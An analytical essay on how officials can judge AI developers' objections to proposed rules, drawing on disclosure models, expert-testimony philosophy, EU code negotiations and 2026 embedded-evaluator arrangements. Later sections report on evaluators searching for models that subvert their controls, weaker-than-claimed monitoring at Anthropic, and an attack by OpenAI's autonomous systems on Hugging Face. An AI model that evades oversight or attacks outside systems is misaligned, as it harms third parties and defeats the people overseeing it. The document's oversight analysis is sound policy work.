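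Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that under standard assumptions a better-informed speaker reports only which segment of the range contains the true value. Under further assumptions, the listener does better as the two sides' preferences become more alike. An official might therefore believe a company that says it needs "days, not hours" but place little weight on its request for exactly 15 days.

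In the model, the speaker knows the truth, lying carries no penalty, and the listener knows how far the speaker's wishes differ from the listener's own. All three assumptions often fail in AI rulemaking. A company may not know how long the work would take, because it has never timed its engineers. It may also be more truthful than the model predicts, because its letter is public and it will need the same committee to believe it next year. But an official who underestimates how much extra time the company wants will give its answer too much weight.

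### Evidence that a company could have shown

The second group of models concerns evidence the listener can check. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller can stay silent or state a minimum, such as "at least six," but cannot lie. Buyers who hear "at least six" conclude the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. Buyers who hear nothing conclude the box is empty. Since buyers assume the worst that fits the seller's statement, the seller does best by disclosing the exact number.

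*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same conclusion with a model that Milgrom suggested could also describe a regulated firm trying to influence a regulator. The interested party can report or conceal each piece of data it holds, but cannot falsify any. The decision-maker assumes that anything missing is unfavorable, so the interested party discloses everything.

If these models applied directly, an official could presume that any records a company leaves out would weaken its claim. Anthropic, for example, said that developers could not specify tests in advance, but it did not compare its early test plans with its final tests. The official would presume that the comparison would have hurt Anthropic's case.

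But the models need strong assumptions. Grossman assumes that checking a statement takes no money or effort and that communicating it takes almost none. He mentions a doctor who would have to give a patient years of medical training to explain his contribution to the study of ulcers. The doctor might just say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world," which the patient can't check. An engineer who has three pages to explain why a test is hard to reproduce can face a similar problem. Milgrom assumes that the decision-maker can detect withholding, and so can even verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." An official usually can't tell whether a company has relevant logs that it hasn't disclosed.

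A company can also have a legitimate reason to keep its evidence secret. Detailed results from a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons might help someone trying to build one. A log may contain users' private conversations, or show rivals how the company trains its models. In such cases a company might withhold the evidence even if its claim is true, so the secrecy is a weaker reason to doubt the claim.

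Bayes' rule can show how much a company's failure to publish supporting records should lower an official's confidence in its claim. Suppose the company would publish such records with probability 0.80 if the claim were true, and would find and publish some that looked supportive with probability 0.10 if it were false. If it publishes none, the likelihood ratio is 0.20/0.90, and a starting probability of 0.30 that the claim is true falls to about 0.09. If a genuine need for secrecy reduced the 0.80 to 0.30, the ratio would be 0.70/0.90, and the probability would fall only to 0.25. The official can try to tell these cases apart by offering to read the records in confidence, since a company that worries only about publication has little reason to refuse.

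Grossman also considers products whose quality nobody can verify directly. A buyer can't inspect how well a factory built a car, but can see whether it breaks down. The buyer will therefore be suspicious of a seller who doesn't offer a full warranty against breakdowns. A developer that says it needs another year to build a reporting system could give a similar guarantee by accepting a reporting duty that starts automatically when the year ends.

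In Milgrom's second version, which is closer to a busy legislative office, the listener can absorb only some of the data, so the interested party presents the most favorable pieces. Suppose a company has timed ten incident reports and tells a committee about the three slowest, which took 60, 55 and 50 hours. The committee should assume that none of the other seven took longer than 50 hours, and that most took less. All three figures can be accurate and still mislead the committee about how long a typical report takes. Staff can reduce the problem by choosing which three reports to see, preferably at random from a complete list.

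### When interested parties oppose one another

Courts rely partly on opposing parties to bring out the facts, and a legislature may hope that companies and their critics will do the same. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) found that, when each side provides verifiable information, a sophisticated decision-maker who knows which facts matter and what each party wants may not need competing parties. For a decision-maker without those advantages, competition is not generally enough, although it can help a great deal if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

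In disputes over AI rules, the groups most opposed to the developers, such as Americans for Responsible Innovation, usually lack the developers' records. Rival developers know much more and sometimes disagree in public, but they often share an interest in avoiding the proposed duty. An official may therefore hear from many opponents, none of whom can disprove a false claim.

Inviting more companies to comment doesn't always help. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, studied speakers who find it burdensome to disclose verifiable information. Under some conditions, each speaker discloses less when others disclose more, and the listener can end up worse off with additional speakers. Five developers might each leave the work of documenting a testing problem to the other four. When concealing information is burdensome instead,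 disclosure by one speaker encourages disclosure by others. Requiring a set of records could create this second situation more easily than an open invitation to write letters.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. The layperson can't judge the subject directly and won't become an expert before having to decide. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

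Arguments are the easiest of these to get, but they are also the hardest to use. Goldman distinguishes being persuaded by an argument's content from noticing how well each expert deals with the other's points. If one expert keeps giving specific rebuttals that the other never answers, a listener who can't judge the rebuttals still has some reason to think the first knows more. He warns that quick, polished answers may only reflect good coaching. An official can use this evidence only if the two sides actually answer each other, which rarely happens when they submit separate letters. It may help to send a company's technical claim to an outside engineer, send the engineer's criticisms back to the company, and see which ones it answers.

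Agreement from other experts counts only if they would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, even if the guru is usually right. In Goldman's notation, X and Y are two experts and H is the disputed claim. Y's agreement adds support only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

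In the earlier example, one company's objection raised the probability to 0.40. If a second company would sign the same letter with probability 0.80 whether or not the claim was true, its signature would leave the probability at 0.40. If the second company first checked its own logs, and would then sign with probability 0.80 if the claim was true but only 0.40 if it was false, its signature would raise the probability to about 0.58. When 46 chief executives ask for a pause, an official should therefore find out how many of them investigated the technical problem separately.

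The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a listener with no evidence about whether experts' opinions are independent could assume they are and count them. Goldman rejected this because people in the same field often take their views from the same third parties. Pollock's assumption seems especially risky for frontier AI, a small field in which companies read the same research and may belong to the same trade associations.

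Goldman counts things like degrees, professional accreditation and the opinions of other specialists as assessments of competence. Officials can easily check whether a witness has trained large models. That experience is good evidence that the witness knows how long a training run takes, but weaker evidence that they know how long a legal compliance team needs or what effect a fine would have. An independent evaluator's assessment of a developer's staff might help more, though officials would need to know who pays the evaluator.

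Goldman notes that an expert's interests are often among the easier things for a layperson to find out. He cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavorable conclusions in 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap doesn't show how many of the company-sponsored conclusions were wrong, since companies may have chosen to test more promising drugs. Goldman also points out that experts on both sides of a dispute often have interests, and that researchers across a whole field may exaggerate their results to attract funding.

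Developers can also have an interest in supporting a rule. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that large technology companies tend to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and that such rules can entrench those companies. He opposes most technology-specific legislation, so his conclusion is contestable. But an official who discounts a developer's objection because of its interests should also ask whether a rule the developer endorses would burden its smaller rivals. Otherwise the official will give the industry's support too much weight.

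Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of which experts to trust. A layperson in 2000 could not say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. Laypeople can check old predictions that once required expertise and learn who tends to be right.

Officials have less evidence about the accuracy of companies' past forecasts than they might expect. Forecasts about SB 1047 assumed that it would become law, so the veto left most of them untested. The founders who said in June 2025 that companies couldn't comply with an unfinished EU code made a more testable claim. Several major developers signed the final version, but that doesn't show how difficult it was to comply. A committee could build better records by asking each company to attach a date and a measurable result to its main forecasts, then checking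 them. It should also record the name of the engineer responsible for each factual claim, because a company's reputation for accuracy may depend on people who later leave.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later paper critical of this approach, describes the two options as assessing the issue oneself and assessing the people who testify. Goldman's layperson can only assess the people. A government can also assess the issue if it can hire engineers, pay for experiments or delay a vote. But hiring and testing take time, so a committee with a hearing next week may still have to judge the witness.

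### What businesses cite in federal comments

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines what interested parties tell US regulators in public comments. The researchers collected comments from 40 federal dockets at ten agencies. A docket is the public file for a proposed rule or a request for information. They chose dockets that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response, such as a report or guidance.

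The researchers started with 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing those shorter than two pages, near-duplicates from mass campaigns, and supplementary attachments. They used a language model to extract the citations and tested its output against hand-labeled comments. They then sorted the sources into research articles, legal citations, government resources and websites. Their statistical models adjusted for comment length and allowed for differences among organizations and dockets.

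| Type of commenter | All citations, compared with businesses | Research articles, compared with businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times | about 8 times |
| Civil society organizations | 2.3 times | about 3 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times | about 6 times |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times | no clear difference |
| Individuals | 0.6 times | about 0.6 times |

Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses, which may mean companies leave the legal argument to their associations. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea that industry captures regulators by supplying more technical evidence than anyone else.

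Preprints, which are papers released before peer review, made up 41.9% of all citations to research articles, with no reliable difference among types of commenter. In an exploratory check, the share was higher among businesses' citations to their own research, at 64.1%, compared with 48.6% for civil society organizations and 38.5% for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations, 75 of them to preprints, and preprints are normal in AI research, so it is weak evidence that companies avoid review. Universities' own work made up 40.3% of the research that universities cited, against 15.6% for businesses. These figures don't support the researchers' statement, in their discussion, that businesses most often refer to their own research.

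The study has two serious limits for judging a frontier developer's objection. Its "business" category covers companies of every kind, commenting on anything from copyright to medical products, and frontier developers are a tiny part of it. Citations also don't measure operating knowledge. An engineer who writes that a particular test took six weeks may be giving the agency its most useful fact without citing anything. The researchers excluded spreadsheets and extra attachments, where a company might put such data, although they found that the extra attachments were mostly duplicates and background material.

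Even so, the results suggest that officials will often have to judge business comments with little outside evidence to check. Tran and colleagues cite a survey in which 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. An agency could ask AI developers directly for operating data instead of expecting to find it in footnotes.

### Information capture and the official's own judgment

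Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains enough influence over its regulator to turn the rules to its own benefit. Engstrom (2013) distinguishes the classic account from a newer one. In the classic account, a few companies each have much to gain or lose while each member of the public loses only a little, so the companies organize better and keep winning. In the newer account, often called cognitive or cultural capture, regulators gradually come to think as the industry does, without any need for bribes or threats.

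Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes a third route, through the volume of information. Congress and the courts have not required participants in US rulemaking to filter what they submit, and participants have incentives to submit too much. Wagner's shorter version of the article (2011) adds that legal doctrines meant to open agencies' decisions to the public have made this worse. Participants can overwhelm an agency with so much complex material that only well-informed insiders can follow the decision. A company with a large technical staff can keep up longer than a small advocacy group.

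The comment study doesn't refute Wagner. It compared citations in comments of equal length, so it couldn't show whether large companies send more pages overall, or whether officials struggle to read them. A long technical comment with few citations might be the kind of document Wagner worries about. An agency could ask for a two-page summary that lists each factual claim with its supporting record, with the rest in an appendix.

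Kevin Wei and colleagues examined the question in AI in a 2024 interview study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. Tran and colleagues cite it among work that considers AI regulation vulnerable to capture. Interviews can uncover private meetings and informal influence that do not appear in a docket. They show less reliably how often such influence changes a rule, because even well-placed people may not know why a legislator gave way.

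The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argued in 2013, as Tran and colleagues report, that a rule matching one group's wishes is not enough by itself to establish capture. California's adoption of the 15-day reporting deadline that Anthropic wanted could be a result of capture, but legislators could also have been persuaded by a good argument. To tell which happened, an investigator would need to know what else legislators considered, whether they tested the company's reasons, and whether they would have accepted the same evidence from someone without lobbyists.

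Cultural capture is especially hard for officials to notice because it can change the probability they start from. Suppose that after two years of meetings mostly with developers, an official comes to think that a typical duty has a 0.60 chance of being unworkable instead of 0.30. The same objection, with its likelihood ratio of 1.58, now raises the official's estimate to 0.70 instead of 0.40, although the company has supplied no new evidence. An official can guard against this by writing down a starting estimate and the reasons for it before reading the letter, and by asking a colleague who hasn't attended those meetings to do the same.

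## Comparing an objection with what the developer does

An official who has written down a starting estimate still needs evidence to revise it, and the company's own conduct is one source. Conduct is usually harder to fake than a claim in a letter, because running a test or giving an outsider a desk takes money and effort.

The official first restates the objection as a prediction about what the company would do if the objection were true. If a company says that giving outsiders deep access to its models is too dangerous, it would be expected to refuse such access to anyone it is free to refuse. If it says that repeating tests every six months would waste its safety staff's time, it would be expected to repeat them less often when it isn't required to. The official can't draw a prediction from a complaint that a rule is "burdensome", and should ask for a more specific claim before going further.

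Then the official looks at what the company did before the rule was proposed, when it had little reason to adjust its practices for how they would look to others. If the rule passes, compliance shows that the company could meet it, but not how much money or effort that took. Anything the company later does voluntarily shows that it expected, at that time, to gain more than it would lose. Conduct can also support an objection. A company that has paid for years to keep something secret probably does believe that disclosure would hurt.

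### A paper with no names on it

In early 2025, the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* set out a group of providers' objections to the second draft of the EU code. The paper is in the German parliament's lobby register, where lobbyists must upload the main position papers they send to federal officials. The group describes itself as providers of general-purpose AI models and mentions "the companies endorsing this letter," but the text doesn't name any company or indicate who filed it. The group also cautions that the paper may not fully express each company's views.

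Anthropic and OpenAI may or may not have endorsed the paper, so nobody can use it to show that either company took a position in 2025 and abandoned it in 2026. An official can still use any frontier developer's conduct to help test whether something is feasible, but that conduct can suggest the company didn't believe the objection only if the company endorsed it. The European Commission could have resolved this by asking each provider in the drafting group whether it endorsed the paper.

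The register also holds an unsigned *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* with many of the same complaints. The two papers may well come from the same companies, so the second adds little support to the first.

### Access for outside evaluators

The second draft would have given outside evaluators grey-box and white-box access, meaning access to some or all of a model's weights and internal workings. The providers called this "a red line." They said it could create serious security weaknesses and expose intellectual property while doing little for safety. They wanted outsiders restricted to API access and barred from publishing their results. They also wanted outside assessment to be optional, and encouraged only if a provider both lacked the expertise to do the work itself and could not show that its model added no further risk.

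Two of these points, that deeper access endangers security and that it adds little to safety, are factual claims. The point about who should control publication is mostly a policy preference.

In their position paper, the providers argued that deep access might conflict with the code's own security rules, but they also asked the drafters to delete the measures on protecting stored weights and controlling access to them. A company could hold both views if it already guarded its weights well and disliked being told how. Even so, its security argument is weaker if it relies on rules the company wants removed.

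OpenAI's earlier conduct is evidence against treating outside assessment as exceptional. OpenAI reports that it has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints (saved copies of an unfinished model) since it launched GPT-4 in 2023. In July 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, that outside testers had received both early checkpoints and near-final versions of its o3 model. But early access can still be shallow, since a tester can query an unfinished model through an API without ever seeing its weights, so this record can't be used to judge the red line itself.

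The final code gave providers most of what they wanted on the depth of evaluators' access, but it did not make outside evaluation optional. The third draft still required outside assessment before release, except for models similar to ones already judged safe. In the final code, the drafters kept that duty and added an exception for a provider that searches for a qualified evaluator and finds none. They also replaced the general demand for white-box access with a looser standard of adequate access. After release, a provider has to let some independent evaluators use its most capable model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, but it may do this through an API.

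### Repeating evaluations every six months

The providers said that being required to re-run evaluations every six months was overly burdensome. They proposed re-evaluating a model after material changes to it, instead of on what they called arbitrary timelines.

Two developers' own safety frameworks already measured testing intervals partly in months. Anthropic's version of October 2024 called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) or after six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 aimed for an evaluation after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

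The companies' conduct undermines the complaint about how often the draft requires testing, but supports the complaint about what triggers it. Google DeepMind's interval was half as long as the one in the draft. But both companies were counting months of improvement to a model. Neither had promised to retest an unaltered model, and the providers were asking for something close to an exemption for such models.

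The final code's drafters seem to have taken a similar view. A provider must send the EU's AI Office an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. The provider must update the report sooner if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds.

### Exact parameter counts

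A model's parameters are, in practice, its weights, and their number is a rough guide to its size. The providers said that exact parameter counts were trade secrets and that the draft's documentation duties went far beyond the law. They suggested reporting size in broad ranges.

The legal claim is weak for the number of parameters, because the AI Act's annex requires a provider's technical documentation to include it.

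Developers' conduct gives more support to the claim about secrecy. OpenAI published the size of GPT-3, 175 billion parameters, in 2020, but in 2023 it declined to give the size of GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Meta and Mistral have published counts for models whose weights anyone can download, but anyone with the weights could count the parameters anyway. Developers that sell closed models have treated size as sensitive since before the EU had any rule about it.

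That evidence is about public disclosure, though, and under the code providers disclose to a regulator. The third draft gathered the required items into one documentation form. On the final form, providers record the total to at least two significant figures, such as 7.3 × 10^10, and they give it to the AI Office only on request. Rounding to two figures leaves an error of at most 5%, while a band of 50 to 100 billion would leave the true number uncertain by a factor of two. The drafters therefore refused to accept bands as a substitute and relied on confidentiality. A company that still objected would have to argue that the AI Office can't keep the figure secret, which isn't a claim about models.

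### Storing the weights

The providers also wanted the drafters to drop the measures on stored weights. They objected to keeping weights on dedicated devices and to a future duty to use confidential computing, in which special hardware protects data even while a program is using it. They said that disclosing where the weights were stored would create a security risk. They preferred rules that set a security goal and let companies choose how to meet it.

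The third draft tied the duty to a security level defined by the research organization RAND, designed to protect against well-resourced attackers without state backing. The final code requires each provider to define the attackers it is guarding against, who must include outsiders of that kind and its own insiders. It still lists specific measures, including encryption and an internal register of every place where the weights are stored, but a provider may use others if they achieve the same objectives. The commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights are already public.

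A developer's conduct is hard to interpret when the proposed rule is a duty to protect model weights, because the developer already has commercial reasons to stop rivals from stealing them. If it protects its weights voluntarily, that suggests the duty would add little work, and just as strongly that it would add little protection, unless some companies lag behind the rest.

| Objection | What the providers wanted | Final code |
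|---|---|---|
| White-box and grey-box access | API access only; outside assessment optional | Depth softened, API allowed after release; outside assessment kept, with exceptions |
| Evaluations every six months | Evaluations after material changes | Six-monthly reports kept; unchanged models excused |
| Exact parameter counts | Broad bands | Count kept, to two significant figures |
| Rules on storing weights | Delete them; set goals instead | Duty kept; companies may choose equivalent measures |

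The number of commitments also fell, from at least 21 in the second draft to 18 in the third and 12 in the final code. The drop overstates the change, because the drafters merged some commitments and moved detail into appendices.

### Reading the signatures

Most of the large developers signed this softened text. Google signed too, but Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote on July 30, 2025 that the Act and the code still risked slowing AI in Europe. He cited departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and requirements that could expose trade secrets. Google evidently found the code acceptable but still thought it had drawbacks.

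Signing was voluntary, but Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, point out that showing compliance with the AI Act by another route takes extensive effort. A company might therefore sign a code it finds burdensome because the alternative is more burdensome. A company that signs has also only promised to follow the code.

Meta's refusal to sign the code is less informative about feasibility than it looks. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Both objections are legal, and he did not say that Meta's engineers were unable to comply. Nemitz and Oueslati add that Meta had announced in February that it would not sign, months before the text was final. If Meta would have refused almost any version, its refusal is weak evidence about whether the final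 one was feasible.

xAI's choice is more useful, because it was selective. The safety and security chapter, the only one it signed, contains the duties on outside evaluators, six-monthly reports and stored weights. xAI stayed out of the chapter that asks for parameter counts. At least one frontier developer, then, was willing to accept the duties that the providers had attacked as dangerous or wasteful while declining the ones about disclosure and copyright.

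Nemitz and Oueslati argue that companies habitually object to rules and then comply with them. They write that Google first claimed it could not handle requests under Europe's "right to be forgotten" and now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year, and that carmakers called emission limits excessive but met them soon afterwards. Nemitz is a former Commission official and both writers wanted a strict code, so they had reason to pick cases that ended this way. A fair count would also include rules that legislators repealed or that companies met only on paper. Still, the examples show that when a company says "we can't," it sometimes means "we haven't yet built the system to do it," and an official can ask which it means.

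### Anthropic's resident evaluators

The most striking conduct on access came more than a year after the code was final, and it followed an earlier voluntary exercise. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR could read the models' raw chains of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it answers, but the companies decided which non-public information it could disclose. Meta took part even though it had refused the code.

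Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. It explained that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the material would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would show the material to outsiders and let them publish reasoned conclusions.

A Japanese editor, 春夏冬 (2026), gives the most detailed account of the terms in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on its hardware, with roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. The six are bound by an enforceable contract and kept separate from the rest of METR.

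Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and information about its models' architecture from evaluators. It says it withholds architecture because evaluators also work with other companies, and because architecture is easy to leak and seldom matters to a risk assessment. If it does matter, staff can share it with explicit approval. This exclusion covers much of what providers wanted to keep out of their documentation in 2025. Anthropic gave evaluators very broad access and still treated model design as a trade secret, which is some evidence that the trade-secret objection was sincere, at least at one company.

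METR can publish without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic can require redactions in categories fixed in advance and decides what belongs in them, but METR may state publicly what access it received. Anthropic's other evaluators see less and have weaker rights to publish.

A developer's redactions can remove much of the evidence from an outside assessment. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. This right was broader than the one Anthropic had described three weeks earlier. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it had also kept the right to tell readers about redactions, which is the only reason they know that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that this evidence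 could help other developers move faster.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" for independent evaluators. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described narrower access. The company had agreed terms with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a particular job.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them during training, testing and internal use. METR's first task is to search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehavior that the company's own tests missed. Goodfire, which specializes in reading models' internal workings, will analyze them mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The commentator Mowshowitz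 thinks this looks a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, sets out the terms of its access in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Starting in early December, its staff get six weeks of access to a handful of models and selected internal evaluations. OpenAI approves the individuals and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce takes no payment, and it says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access.

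| Arrangement | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of the internal risk team; no customer data, privileged material or, normally, architecture | No veto; redactions within set categories, which Anthropic interprets |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; approved staff contacts | Redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
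| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected evaluations and transcripts | Redaction of non-public information; no published results on internal-only models |

As Mowshowitz quotes the terms, Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will see them even if the public doesn't.

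In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers said that this fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

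### What the later access proves

All this counts heavily against one reading of the red line, that no developer can give outsiders access beyond an API without unacceptable risk, because two developers have judged that risk acceptable for their own most valuable property. It counts much less against the claim that a law requiring such access would be dangerous.

Likelihood ratios show how strongly a developer's volunteering deep access to a favored evaluator counts against each of two claims: that deep access is dangerous under any conditions, and that it is dangerous only with evaluators the company hasn't chosen. Suppose an official gives each claim a probability of 0.50 and thinks a developer would volunteer this access with probability 0.30 if the claim were false. If the first claim were true, a developer would hardly ever volunteer access, say with probability 0.05, so seeing it happen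 lowers that claim's probability to about 0.14. If the second were true, a developer might still volunteer access to a favored evaluator with probability 0.25, so that claim's probability falls only to about 0.45. These inputs are invented, but any plausible ones will show the same gap.

The choice of partner matters a good deal in these cases. OpenAI screens Transluce's people, and Anthropic picked METR. Before the October terms appeared, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has close social ties to Anthropic's staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges meant this as a criticism of METR's independence, but it also weakens any argument that uses METR's access to support a general mandate, since a company takes less risk with people it knows and whose access it can end.

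The number of outside teams also matters. If each team had a 1% chance per year of leaking something serious, twenty teams across the industry would have about an 18% chance of at least one such leak per year, assuming the risks were independent. Better precautions that cut each team's risk to 0.1% would reduce the total to about 2%. Whether a mandate is safe therefore depends mostly on the precautions that come with it, and the red line ruled out discussing those.

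METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole an API key for using public models, and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The providers' worry about outsiders' security was therefore reasonable, but the API access they preferred did not remove the problem. Working on the developer's own machines, as METR does at Anthropic, may be safer than some kinds of remote access. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* also describes new security requirements that Anthropic has set for evaluators. These precautions may partly explain why a company could accept access in late 2026 that it would have had good reason to refuse at the start of 2025.

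The companies' interests had changed as well. NPR reported that Altman made his promise after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and after Anthropic had said it would bring evaluators in. Companies had also pledged, in a White House accord, to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Letting evaluators in now earned companies public trust and perhaps some influence over future law. A developer may have thought the risk was as large as before but accepted it because it had more to gain.

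The providers' other factual claim, that deep access would do little for safety, is less well supported. 春夏冬 reports that in a review published on October 20, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misbehavior was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than the company's safeguards. Unpublished examples had persuaded METR that some risks were higher, and Anthropic's monitoring weaker, than the public material suggested. METR did that review under the older terms, with less access than the resident team has now. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells its expertise and gains from wider access, so its argument should be discounted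 as much as a developer's. METR's assessment is better evidence because it changed when METR saw more.

None of this shows that evaluators need the weights. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said reproducing a test may require the weights. But much of what METR learned came from documents and examples of past behavior, which a company can show to an outsider without handing over a model. A drafter could require access to those records first and reserve white-box access for tests that can't work without it.

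A drafter could also copy many of the 2026 conditions into a rule, such as a small named team, company hardware and a list of excluded material. The company's freedom to choose its evaluator is harder to copy without giving up independence. The FRONTIER Act's system of licensed verifiers would divide that choice between the government and the company. Anthropic aims to have a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. Its acceptance of evaluators it did not pick would be much stronger evidence about a mandate than its invitation to METR.

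## Comparing rival developers and their own staff

A developer's conduct shows only what that company can tolerate. Comparing rival developers can help show whether a problem comes from the technology, because they train similar models on similar chips and test them in similar ways. If a duty is unworkable for one, it should cause trouble for the others too. Their preferences may still differ, since they have different customers, relations with governments and views about risk.

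When one developer calls a duty unworkable and another accepts it, an official should find out why they disagree. The reason may be technical, since a company that publishes its weights has problems that a company selling only API access doesn't. It may be commercial, if a delay would make one company miss an important launch, or political, if one company expects gentler rules from Congress. If the reason is technical, both companies may be right about their own models. A commercial or political reason can explain why a company objects, but it doesn't show that the duty is unworkable.

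A company's acceptance of a rule is most informative when the rule would bind that company. Suppose an official has heard one company's objection to a duty and thinks there is a 40% chance that the duty is unworkable. If a rival would have a 50% chance of endorsing a workable duty and a 5% chance of endorsing an unworkable one, its endorsement lowers the official's estimate to about 6%. But if the rival wanted credit for supporting the bill and expected it to fail, it might have a 30% chance of endorsing even an unworkable duty, and the official's estimate would fall only to 29%.

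### Evaluations every four months in Massachusetts

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate passed an economic development bill that would make large AI developers hire outsiders to evaluate their models at least every 120 days. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, calls this a first for a US state. The rule would apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and carry fines of up to $3 million, according to 中财网's *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (2026).

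Under Senator Rush's amendment, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), evaluators would assess each type of catastrophic risk, judge how far the models could automate AI research, and review the developer's own risk report, which the developer would have to update every 180 days. The developer would have to answer reasonable questions and provide its most capable models and any other material the evaluators reasonably needed. The developer could require evaluators to work on its premises and restrict their note-taking. The evaluators would publish a redacted report within 30 days of delivering it to the developer. The state could not use the findings to halt development.

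Anthropic called the Massachusetts bill "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country," as Ryan reports, and argued that the industry should not assess its own safety. Both statements express preferences. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that the company's head of state and local government relations also made a forecast, saying that innovation could continue under the bill. Anthropic did not publicly support that forecast with figures on how long an evaluation takes.

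OpenAI was more specific, warning that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people against the risks lawmakers fear. Donnie Fowler, its head of US state policy, compared the yearly audits in Illinois to a car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and reassembling it. He is right that the Massachusetts evaluators would look deeper. They would form their own view of the danger, while an Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a company follows its own safety framework.

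The comparison works less well for delay. The amendment's evaluation clause sets a schedule but doesn't make a developer wait for a report before releasing a model. Any delay would be indirect, perhaps because the engineers preparing a release also had to answer evaluators' questions, or because managers wanted a favorable report first. OpenAI could estimate the staff time from its work with the outside assessors it took on in November. Anthropic backed the bill even though it would face the same delay, since its Mythos model also finds software vulnerabilities.

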